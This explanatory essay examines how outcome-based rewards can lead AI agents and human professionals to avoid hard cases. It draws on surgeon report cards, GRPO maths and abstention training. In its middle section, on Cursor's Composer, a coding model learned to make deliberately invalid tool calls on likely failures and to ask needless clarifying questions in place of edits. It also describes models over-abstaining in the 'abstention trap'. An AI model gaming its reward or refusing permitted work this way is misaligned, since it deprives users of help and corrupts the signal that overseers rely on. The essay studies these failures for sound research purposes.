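# Hard-case avoidance by AI agents that choose their own tasks, users or refusals

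## Outcome pay, hard cases and how an AI system could avoid them

Outcome pay is reward or payment that depends on how a case turns out. A lawyer who takes a share of the settlement receives outcome pay, as does a clinic whose fee rises when its patients recover. Developers do something similar when they train AI systems. They score a model's finished work, for example by running tests on code it wrote, and adjust the model to make high-scoring work more likely.

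Outcomes depend on the case as well as the work, so anyone who is paid by outcome and can choose cases can do well by working better or by picking easier cases. Case selection hardly mattered for AI systems while humans assigned all their tasks. Some systems can now decline a request, pass it to a person, choose from a list of jobs, affect which users come back or write the problems they train on. Whether they avoid the cases most likely to fail is partly an empirical question and partly a question about how the scoring works.

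A *hard case* is a task or user for which this agent (a person, a company or an AI system) is unlikely to achieve a good measured outcome, or needs much more time. A software bug can be hard for one coding model and routine for another. *Added value* is the difference between the outcome with the agent's help and without it. *Hard-case avoidance* means turning away or dropping cases because they would lower the agent's reward, even though attempting them would do more good than not attempting them. A *justified refusal* is declining a case because an attempt would do harm or because someone else would handle it better.

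Avoidance and justified refusal look the same in the agent's own record, since both remove likely failures. Telling them apart requires knowing what an attempt would have achieved and what happened to the case afterwards. For an AI model, the "because" in the definition of avoidance is satisfied if declining raised the reward during training and training made the model decline more often for that reason, whether or not the model wants to protect its score.

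### One hundred cases

Suppose an agent faces 100 cases, 60 easy and 40 hard. Easy cases succeed 90 percent of the time with the agent's help and 80 percent without it. Hard cases succeed 40 percent of the time with help and 5 percent without. If the agent takes every case, it can expect 54 easy successes and 16 hard ones, a success rate of 70 percent. Taking only the easy cases raises its expected success rate to 90 percent.

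Without help, 48 of the easy cases and 2 of the hard ones would have succeeded. The agent's help therefore adds 20 successes, 14 of them in hard cases. Turning the hard cases away raises the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points but eliminates 70 percent of the successes its help adds.

Whether this is worth the agent's while depends on the pay rule.

| Pay rule | Takes all 100 | Takes only the 60 easy |
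|---|---|---|
| 1 point per success | 70 | 54 |
| Average success rate | 70% | 90% |
| 1 point per success, minus 1 per failure | 40 | 48 |
| Bonus of 50 if at least 80% succeed | 0 | 50 |
| 1 point per success added by the help | 20 | 6 |

Pay per success does not by itself reward avoidance, because each hard case earns 0.4 points on average and failures carry no penalty. If pay depends on the agent's average success rate, a case helps only if its chance of success is above the average of the rest, so even a case with a 65 percent chance would lower the average of an agent at 70 percent. With a penalty of one point per failure, a hard case is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, though a penalty below two-thirds of a point would leave its value positive. If pay depends on reaching a threshold of 80 percent, the agent can accept 15 of the 40 hard cases and still expect to reach exactly 80 percent,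 so it would turn away 25, or a few more to allow for bad luck. This avoidance is harder to notice, because an observer who sees the agent accept some hard cases might well conclude that nothing is wrong.

When time is limited, even pay per success gives an agent a reason to avoid hard cases. Suppose an easy case takes one hour and a hard case takes three, and the agent has 60 hours and plenty of both kinds waiting. It would get 54 successes from 60 easy cases but only 8 from 20 hard ones. Yet the hard cases would add 7 successes beyond what would have happened anyway, while the easy cases would add 6. That small advantage disappears if hard cases take four hours each, because the agent could then take only 15 and add 5.25 successes. Taking the easy cases first would then be a sensible use of scarce time rather than avoidance.

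Pay for added value, in the last row of the table, gives the agent an incentive to choose the right cases. But nobody observes added value directly, because a record of finished cases shows which ones succeeded, not which would have succeeded without the agent.

### Surgeons' report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

One of the best-documented examples among human professionals comes from heart surgery. In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. A surgeon's reputation can depend on these "report cards", so they work much like outcome pay even though they involve no payment.

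Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, which should remove the gain from picking healthy ones. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives reasons why it may not. Doctors know more about a patient's condition than any database records, so they can pick patients who are healthier than their recorded data suggest. If skill matters most for very ill patients, weak surgeons also have a motive to treat mostly healthy ones, because this makes them hard to tell from good surgeons. And since each surgeon's score rests on few operations, bad luck can badly hurt a ranking, so a cautious surgeon has reason to avoid risky patients even when the adjustment is right on average.

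To test this, Dranove and colleagues used the 1987 to 1994 claims of elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They compared the change over time in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital use in the year before admission. They followed patients who had bypass surgery and patients admitted with a heart attack. Bypass surgery is mostly elective, so surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but hospitals have little choice over who arrives with a heart attack. The data on about 1.77 million heart-attack patients therefore show what happened to people who might need the operation, whether or not they had it.

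After the report cards, the illness severity of bypass patients in the two states fell by roughly 4 to 5 percent relative to other states, while heart-attack patients showed no such fall. The chance that a heart-attack patient would have bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on when the report cards are assumed to have taken effect, from a base of about 13 percent. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. The report cards raised sicker patients' rate of readmission for heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, on a base of 9.4 percent. The evidence on deaths is weaker, since deaths among sicker patients rose significantly under one assumed starting date but not under the other.

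Among patients who had the operation, meanwhile, one-year mortality fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had concluded from such figures that report cards improved surgery. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to a healthier mix of surgical patients. This is a real case of the effect behind the jump from 70 to 90 percent in the example above.

The authors infer selection from averages and observed no refusals, though they cite a survey in which 63 percent of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards. Some of the movement was probably good for patients. Teaching hospitals took on more severely ill heart-attack patients, which is consistent with sick patients finding better hospitals. The authors judge the net effect harmful, but that judgment covers at most four years. They think a report card covering everyone with an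 illness, instead of only those who had an operation, might do better.

### Why a model that is dealt its prompts gains nothing from easy ones

A surgeon can send a patient away. In the usual way of training a language model on outcomes, the model has no equivalent move.

Training proceeds in *episodes*. An episode is one stretch of behaviour that training scores as a unit, such as one answer or one coding session, and the score is the *reward*. The model itself is a *policy*: given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the goal as the highest expected reward $J(\theta)$ when prompts come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change $\theta$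 so that this expected reward goes up:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_y \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change to the model's parameters that makes response $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely, $R(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathcal{D}(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ comes up. In training, the model responds to a prompt, and this change is applied in proportion to the reward for the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to ordinary learning from examples, except that the examples are the model's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

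The remaining symbol, $b$, is the *baseline*, or expected reward. Training subtracts it from the actual reward so that it reinforces only responses that do better than expected. The baseline makes learning less noisy without changing its average direction. A bonus given to every response to a prompt cancels out because the responses' probabilities add up to one, so they cannot all become more likely.

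Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, gets its baseline by having the model try the same prompt several times. As *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts from a given distribution, generates a group of responses to each, scores them, and compares each score with its group's average. If nine of ten attempts at an easy prompt succeed, the average is 0.9, so each success counts as +0.1 and the failure as −0.9. If four of ten attempts at a hard prompt succeed, each success counts as +0.6 and each failure as −0.4. Both groups sum to zero, so the model gains nothing overall from drawing the easy prompt. A success on the hard prompt also counts six times as much as a success on the easy one. The common form of GRPO, which *RM-R1* (2025) describes, also divides these numbers by the spread of rewards within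 the group. This changes how strongly each prompt counts, but each group still sums to zero.

Most of the protection, though comes from assigning prompts to the model. The prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$ does not depend on $\theta$, so no change to the model can alter the proportion of easy prompts, and expected reward can rise only if the model gets better at something. This holds for other baselines too. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a method that makes one attempt per prompt and centres rewards across different prompts. In the 100-case example the average would be 0.7, so a success on an easy prompt would count as +0.3 and a failure on a hard one as −0.7. Each update would then depend partly on which prompts were sampled, but this effect averages out over many updates.

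When every attempt at a prompt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training can therefore neglect very hard problems even when the model isn't avoiding them. In practice, the responses often come from a slightly older copy of the model. Engineers correct for this by reweighting the responses, usually with a cap on the weights. Han and Hu show that under such caps, a constant added to all rewards no longer cancels exactly and so affects the gradient. This can distort the comparison between responses, but it doesn't let the model pick its prompts.

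### Four openings

The argument depends on $\mathcal{D}$ staying fixed and on every response being an attempt. If $V(x)$ is the model's average reward on prompt $x$, then expected reward is $\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)V(x)$. This sum can grow because $V$ improves or because $\mathcal{D}$ shifts towards prompts where $V$ is already high. In the example, changing the case mix (the proportions of easy and hard cases among those that count towards the score) from 60:40 to 80:20 raises the success rate from 70 to 80 percent with no gain in skill.

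If a model can decline within an episode, comparing attempts at the same prompt doesn't protect against hard-case avoidance, because refusals are among the responses compared. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a refusal 0, and ten responses to a hard prompt include two successes, three failures and five refusals. The group average is −0.1, so each refusal counts as +0.1, while the five real attempts count as −0.1 on average, and training shifts the model towards refusing. If failures also scored 0, refusing would never beat trying. The result depends on the scores for failing and declining, as it does when developers reward a language model for answering "I don't know". Letting a model choose from a list of jobs gives it more ways to avoid hard cases, since each choice turns the other jobs down.

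**Cases dropped from the data.** *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on agentic tasks, which take many steps and involve tools. The system discards attempts that exceed their deadline and keeps a group of attempts only if enough of them finish. Suppose that three of the six failures on the hard prompt above run past the deadline. Each would have counted as −0.4 but now counts as nothing, so training no longer discourages whatever produced these failures. A model could in principle drift towards letting failing attempts run past the deadline, though the rule alone doesn't show that any model has done so. The report describes the rule simply as a way to keep training efficient. A rule that left declined cases out of an average would have a similar effect, because it would reward the success rate instead of each success.

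**Influence over who comes next.** If users with hard problems give up and leave, $\mathcal{D}$ starts to depend on how the model treats them. The formula above omits this dependence, so training on single conversations does not directly reward driving users away. Driving them away can become advantageous if one episode spans many users, so that early behaviour changes later rewards, or if a company keeps the version of a model with the best average.

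**Control over the training problems.** Some systems write or select the problems they train on, so $\mathcal{D}$ is an output of the system. Rewarding such a system only for the share of its problems that it solves would favour trivial problems.

### What delay adds

Every case so far has produced its result at once, but many outcomes people care about take weeks or years. This delay makes hard cases less attractive even where none of the four openings is deliberate.

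The simplest effect is that cases aren't scored until they close. If the 60 easy cases close within a month and the 40 hard ones take a year, the agent's recorded score is 90 percent for most of the year. Anyone who adjusts the agent during that time is using results from the easy cases alone.

A small version of this already occurs inside training systems, where the delays last minutes or hours. To save computing time, many developers let the model update as soon as enough attempts have finished. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) notes that shorter responses tend to finish first and so dominate the early training batches. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same bias and adds that it could teach a model false links between a response's length and its reward. To counter this, DeepSeek's system can limit how many tasks from each dataset run at once and can discard some of the short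 responses that finish early. Solar's system generates several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, so that slow ones have time to finish. It also drops long attempts when too much of their content comes from outdated versions of the model.

How much the lost attempts matter depends on which ones are lost. *DORA* (2026), a report on a training system built to keep every attempt, groups problems by how many of 16 attempts succeeded. Problems with 8 to 11 successes had a reward variance of 1.0, against 0.25 for those with 15 or 16. Variance matters because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. The more informative problems also had longer responses, averaging about 3,400 characters against 2,700, so a system that stops early would tend to lose them first. The longest responses, averaging nearly 3,800 characters, came from problems with 1 to 3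 successes. Because these are fairly modest differences between averages, they show the direction of the bias better than its size.

*VenusRL* (2026) describes a system that gives priority to groups of attempts that are easy to complete, and argues that this does no lasting harm to slow ones. The system caps how far generation may run ahead of training, so only a limited number of short attempts can overtake a long one before it gets its turn. The argument seems sound for a queue with such a cap, but it doesn't apply to a system that deletes attempts after a deadline, or to a business that can always find another quick customer.

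Slow cases also earn less per hour, as in the example with 60 hours to spend. An agent scored on successes per day, or given a fixed amount of computing time, has reason to prefer quick cases even if it would succeed at every slow one.

Finally, delay makes it harder to work out which action deserved the reward, which researchers call the *credit assignment* problem. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as the difficulty of tracing one reward at the end back to the few decisions that produced it. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single final reward becomes a sparser and noisier signal for each step as tasks get longer. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), reports that current methods are tested on episodes of 5 to 30 turns and that the problem is largely unsolved where the reward is itself uncertain. Refusal suffers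 much less from this because it is one decision, near the start, that gets a known score straight away, whereas persisting with a hard case takes hundreds of decisions that share an uncertain reward months later. Training would therefore probably teach a system to refuse sooner than it would teach it to persist, even when persisting earns a higher reward in the end, but this is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured result.

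In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They say most language model training relies on "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. They would also replace short episodes with continuous "streams" of experience that last months or years, so that an agent can accept a setback now for a better result later. Long delays before an outcome is known would then be ordinary.

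Rewarding an AI system for outcomes has a real advantage, since an expert who rates advice in advance can miss good advice that looks odd. Silver and Sutton would also let users shape the reward through their stated goals and feedback, and so correct it when it goes wrong. However, an exam result measures how well a pupil did, not how much the tutor helped. This matters little for a tutor that stays with one pupil, because it can't choose the pupil, just as a model can't choose a prompt it is assigned, and it can only get a better result by teaching better. But a tutor that serves thousands of pupils, is rewarded on their pooled results and can affect which of them stay could raise its score by keeping the pupils who would have passed anyway.

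## Cursor's Composer, a coding agent that dodged tasks it expected to fail

The company Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and Composer is the model behind its coding agent. A programmer describes a change, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on real users had twice taught Composer to avoid work that was likely to score badly. Composer couldn't choose its users or prompts, but both times the way Cursor scored responses made this avoidance possible.

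### Training on live users

Coding models, including Composer, mostly learn in simulation, where developers set a task in a copy of a codebase and score the result. Jackson and colleagues argue that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer, so Cursor adds a stage they call "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards).

Cursor serves a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, to its users and records how they respond. It collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, which is based on its own engineers' coding sessions. If nothing has got significantly worse, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users and repeats the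 process. Each round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version of the model that Cursor is updating, as the policy gradient requires.

Cursor keeps the exact reward secret. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, mentions only signals that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. Cursor has been more open about how it evaluates its agent. It tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that are still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. It also has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message.

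Cursor tested real-time RL on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and the wait for a response fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If the first figure is a share of the edits made, a model could also raise it by skipping risky edits. The drop in dissatisfied messages suggests that users did benefit, but the rate at which each version made edits would have been better evidence of whether the gain came from skipping them.

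### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to, for example, read a file or run a command. A call can be invalid, for instance because it names a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

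The policy gradient can produce this behaviour without any planning by the model. Take one prompt $x$ and suppose the model either makes a real attempt or makes a broken call, the latter with probability $q$. Let $V(x)$ be the average reward for real attempts and $b$ the baseline. Training makes real attempts more or less likely in proportion to $V(x) - b$. A broken call leads to no update at all, because Cursor has thrown the example away. The expected change in the log-odds of a broken call, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, is then proportional to

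$$q(1-q)\,\big(b - V(x)\big)$$

This is positive whenever real attempts at the prompt do worse than the baseline. Training makes the failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the lost probability shifts to the broken call.

If the baseline is 0.7, the average in the 100-case example, the last bracket is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for an easy prompt, so broken calls become rarer. For a hard prompt it is 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3, so broken calls become more common. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart will learn to break its calls only on the hard ones, even though failures carry no penalty. This happens because discarding an example has the same effect as giving it the baseline reward, which on a hard prompt is more than an honest attempt would earn on average. The avoidance can also spread to easier prompts. As hard prompts drop out of the data, the average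 of the remaining scores climbs towards 0.9, and a prompt with an 80 percent chance of success eventually falls below it.

Because of the factor $q$, training can only reinforce broken calls if the model already makes some by accident. Training on live users may also be more prone to the problem than training in simulation. In simulation, developers can use GRPO, which compares attempts at the same prompt. If they remove the broken calls before computing the group's mean, the push towards broken calls disappears on average. A real user's request yields only one attempt, as Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied Composer's training infrastructure, points out in the Sequoia Capital interview. The baseline must then come from somewhere else. Cursor hasn't said where, so the numbers above illustrate the mechanism without reconstructing Composer's training.

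Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call earns a reward of $r$, the expected change becomes proportional to

$$q(1-q)\,\big(r - V(x)\big)$$

and the baseline drops out. With $r = 0$, the same as a failure, the bracket is −0.9 on easy prompts and −0.4 on hard ones, so broken calls decline on both. The fix works as long as a broken call earns less than an average attempt at the same prompt. It also has little downside, because a broken call is never useful and the accidental ones are worth discouraging too.

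The same choice arises with attempts that exceed the maximum length. Some teams discard these, much as Beam's system discards late ones. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, cites mixed results. One group found that discarding overlong attempts made answers to short and medium-length reasoning tasks clearer and more accurate, while another found that it made outputs grow too quickly. This growth is consistent with a drift towards overlong failures, though it could have other causes. Cursor saw no benefit from discarding overlong attempts in small trials and kept them in.

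### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid losing reward for a bad edit by not writing the code. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions.

Suppose a good edit scores +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. Editing then scores better than asking, on average, only if the edit is more likely than not to succeed. A model trained this way would ask too many questions on hard tasks, but it would still edit on easy ones, and its editing rate would level off. Jackson and colleagues write that in Composer's case, a quirk of the reward function meant that "the incentive never reverses", and editing rates fall steeply without intervention. Edits presumably scored worse than questions across a wide range of tasks. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed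 the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it has not published the quirk or the new formula.

Any fix of this kind has to make a needless question score worse than a reasonable edit. In the example, a 0.4-point penalty for asking a question would lower the chance of success above which editing scores better than asking from 50 to 30 percent. Too large a penalty would make the model edit on a guess, which Cursor also wants to avoid. Questions are harder to deal with than broken calls because some questions are appropriate, such as asking which change a developer wants when the request could mean two different ones. Developers often give coding agents vague instructions. The task descriptions in CursorBench have a median length of 390 characters, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

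A stable editing rate doesn't show that the model asks at the right times. It could question clear requests and guess at vague ones while the overall rate stayed the same. For Composer 2, Cursor's researchers describe two narrower tests. One measures how the model handles ambiguous prompts, and the other measures whether it leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. A model that always asked or always edited would do badly on one of them.

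### Tab and the option to stay silent

Cursor had already trained a model that could choose to do nothing. Its autocomplete system, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Tab runs at every keystroke or cursor movement and handles over 400 million requests a day. A wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer, so it is often better to show nothing.

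Shomil Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when $p$ is above 25 percent. The real reward is more complicated and also takes account of a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter in 2022 that hid suggestions scoring below 15 percent. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing poor suggestions.

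The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of typing, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79, and users would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Programmers would then have lost almost no help they wanted, so the drop in suggestions would look like better judgment. A higher acceptance rate alone couldn't have shown this, because a model can also raise it by withholding everything except the most obvious completions.

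Whether staying silent counts as avoidance depends on how well the reward reflects what users gain and lose. The illustrative values treat a rejected suggestion as one-third as bad as an accepted one is good. If a rejected suggestion harmed users only a tenth as much as an accepted one helped them, showing a suggestion would be worthwhile above a 9 percent chance of acceptance. Staying silent when the chance was between 9 and 25 percent would then deprive users of help in the harder cases. Suggestions also vary in value. Completing a bracket saves one keystroke, whereas a correct ten-line change may save minutes and so justifies a lower threshold. Rewarding larger suggestions more partly accounts for this difference.

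Silence also does less harm in Tab than in Composer, because the user didn't ask for a suggestion and Tab can offer one at the next keystroke. Composer users have asked for work to be done, and an unnecessary question or a broken tool call delays it.

### What Cursor's account supports

Cursor itself reported both failures. It has not published how often Composer made broken calls, how the rate varied with task difficulty, or how far it fell after the fix. The evidence on clarifying questions is somewhat better, because Jackson and colleagues include a chart of the editing rate over time and report that changing the reward stabilised it. This suggests that the reward was the cause, although Cursor was replacing checkpoints several times a day and other things could have changed too. It's reasonable to believe that both patterns occurred, since a company has little obvious reason to invent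 a fault in its own product, but their size is unknown.

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it could deliberately break a call, and that it recognised it would not be punished for code it didn't write. This wording goes beyond the evidence, because the formula for broken calls gives the same result for a model that doesn't represent rewards at all, provided something inside it tracks how hard a task is. Cursor doesn't report any reasoning in which Composer referred to the discard rule, though such reasoning would be evidence of intent.

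It's also unclear how much users lost, because nobody has reported what became of the tasks Composer avoided. On a task it would probably have failed, an attempt might have left the user with faulty code to find and undo. Even so, a broken tool call is worse than openly saying a task looks too hard, since it gives the user no reason to try another approach.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real-time training than in simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they need. This argument doesn't fit broken calls well, because the discard rule removed those examples from training along with users' reactions to them, however annoyed the users were. Naman Jain (2026) describes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* how Cursor watches several measures of quality at once. This practice offers some protection, but only if one of those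 measures counts the work that the agent didn't do.

### Longer tasks and newer versions

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Cassano says Cursor is trying to shorten the interval between updates for now but will have to lengthen it again as tasks grow.

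Judging whole outcomes could reward needless questions less, because the requested work would be unfinished. But this works only if the user comes back to judge the work, and someone who abandons a stalled task may leave no signal. If Cursor dropped such sessions from the data, it would recreate the problem it had with broken calls. Slower feedback would also give engineers fewer chances to notice a falling editing rate before it affected many users.

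Long sessions also weaken the penalty for a single bad step. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post, Cursor notes that one failed tool call among hundreds has little effect on the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the available tools, measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to behave at that step as if it had seen the hint. This corrects the bad call directly, however long the session. Cursor presents the method as a fix for ordinary mistakes and doesn't mention whether broken calls or evasive questions have returned, though it still describes updating Composer from user interactions several times a day.

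## Language models rewarded for saying "I don't know"

Some developers deliberately reward a language model for declining to answer, by scoring "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer, whereas Cursor rewarded Composer for avoiding work by accident. Declining in this way, called abstention, is easier to study than a broken tool call because a factual question has a known answer. Researchers can make the model attempt the question anyway and check whether it was right to decline.

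### Why abstention needs a reward

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right therefore earns more on average (0.05 points) than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason models keep producing confident falsehoods. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

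Kalai and his co-authors compare two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on most benchmarks. The researchers want test designers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few tests for falsehoods would leave the others still rewarding guesses.

A model that constantly guesses has the opposite fault to hard-case avoidance, because it attempts cases it should leave alone. Penalising wrong answers corrects this, but it also lets the model get a known score by declining to answer. Whether the model then declines too often depends on the size of the penalty and how the penalty affects training.

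### Chow's threshold

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, an attempt earns on average

$$m(q) = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

Attempting beats abstaining when $m(q)$ is above zero, which means when

$$q > t^* = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This cut-off is called *Chow's threshold* after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970. With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 4.5, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 4.5/5.5, or about 82 percent.

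The penalty λ is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. If λ matches the harm a wrong answer does to the user relative to the benefit of a right one, the model is justified in abstaining when its chance of being right is below the threshold, but the user loses out if it abstains above it. Avoidance can therefore arise because the developer sets λ too high, or because training doesn't bring the model to the threshold that λ implies. With λ = 1, as in the 100-case example, a case with a 40 percent chance of success is worth declining. If a wrong answer did only half as much harm as a right one did good, the correct threshold would be one-third, and declining that case would be a mistake.

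*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a method that also rewards abstaining. A model can stop partway through its reasoning and trigger a fallback, such as a hand-off, for a fixed reward between 0 and 1 that represents the fallback's value. An abstention reward of $a$ changes the threshold to $(\lambda + a)/(1+\lambda)$. If λ = 1, a fallback worth half a point would raise the threshold from 50 to 75 percent.

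*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on $\hat p$, the share of the model's attempts at a question that succeed. The reward is the expected loss that abstaining avoids minus the expected gain it gives up, which is $1 - 2\hat p$ when λ = 1. Abstaining on a question with $\hat p = 0.8$ therefore scores −0.6 instead of 0. Abstaining is still the better choice only when $\hat p$ is below one half, but the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining doubles, which gives training a clearer signal on questions away from that threshold.

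### TruthRL and a group of eight answers

Suppose that GRPO applies the rule with λ = 1 to eight responses to a question: one right answer, six wrong answers and one abstention. The scores add up to 1 − 6 = −5, so the mean, which serves as the baseline, is −0.625. Relative to this baseline, the right answer scores +1.625, each wrong answer −0.375 and the abstention +0.625. Training therefore makes both the right answer and abstaining more likely. The seven attempts to answer total −0.625, which is appropriate because their success rate, one in seven, is below the threshold for answering. But if the model learns the right answer quickly enough, it should no longer decline the question.

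Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used this reward to train two open models, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 7B (7 billion). For comparison, they also trained with a two-valued reward that scores "I don't know" as −1, the same as a wrong answer. The two-valued reward reduced abstention almost to zero.

Training that rewarded abstention cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG, a set of factual questions, from 43.5 to 19.4 percent and raised its right answers from 48.8 to 56.6 percent when the model could consult retrieved documents. The same model trained with the two-valued reward got 60.3 percent right and 39.5 percent wrong. Rewarding abstention thus led to about 4 percentage points fewer right answers and 20 points fewer wrong ones than the two-valued reward. That is a better result for any user who considers avoiding a wrong answer more than a fifth as important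 as getting a right one.

The models declined to answer far more often on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Without documents, Qwen abstained on 91 percent of them and got 3.6 percent right and 5.3 percent wrong. With the two-valued reward, it got 13.2 percent right and 84.8 percent wrong, so most of the refusals were justified at λ = 1. Wei and colleagues attribute the abstentions to the model recognising the limits of its knowledge, but Qwen can't have recognised them very accurately on MuSiQue, because only about 40 percent of the few answers it gave were right.

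They also classify every group that contains an abstention and at least one right answer as discouraging abstention. The group of eight above is a counterexample. With λ = 1, training discourages abstention only in groups where right answers outnumber wrong ones.

### The abstention trap

A group with no right answers gives abstention an even larger advantage. With seven wrong answers and one abstention, the mean reward is −0.875, so the abstention scores 0.875 above the mean and each wrong answer 0.125 below it. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per question. They found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated among the groups that affect how often a model abstains. They call the result an "abstention trap".

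Abstaining also makes a model less likely to produce the right answers that would teach it to attempt the question. Suppose a model is right on 30 percent of its attempts at a question. If it always attempts, the chance that a group of eight responses contains at least one right answer is 94 percent. If it attempts only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 22 percent. Once all eight responses are abstentions, every score is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question.

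Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. Accuracy dropped early at all three batch sizes they tried, and at the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on everything. The versions they went on to compare also abstained heavily. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83 percent of the questions and got 11.9 percent right, down from 23.0 percent before training. In the TruthRL experiments, the same model with the same reward abstained on about 51 percent and got 23.5 percent right. Training details other than the reward evidently matter a great deal.

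Llama also abstained more often on tasks other than factual recall. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, its abstention rate rose from 2 to 28 percent and its accuracy fell from 64.3 to 53.4 percent.

Gao and colleagues propose KARL, a method that bases the reward for abstaining on the model's other responses to the same question. Abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any of the eight responses is right, and +1 if none is. In an earlier stage of training, the reward for half of the questions is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so groups without a right answer have no effect. Llama trained with KARL got 42.7 percent of NaturalQuestions right and 16.7 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. When trained with the ordinary three-valued reward, it got 34.9 percent right and 11.5 percent wrong.

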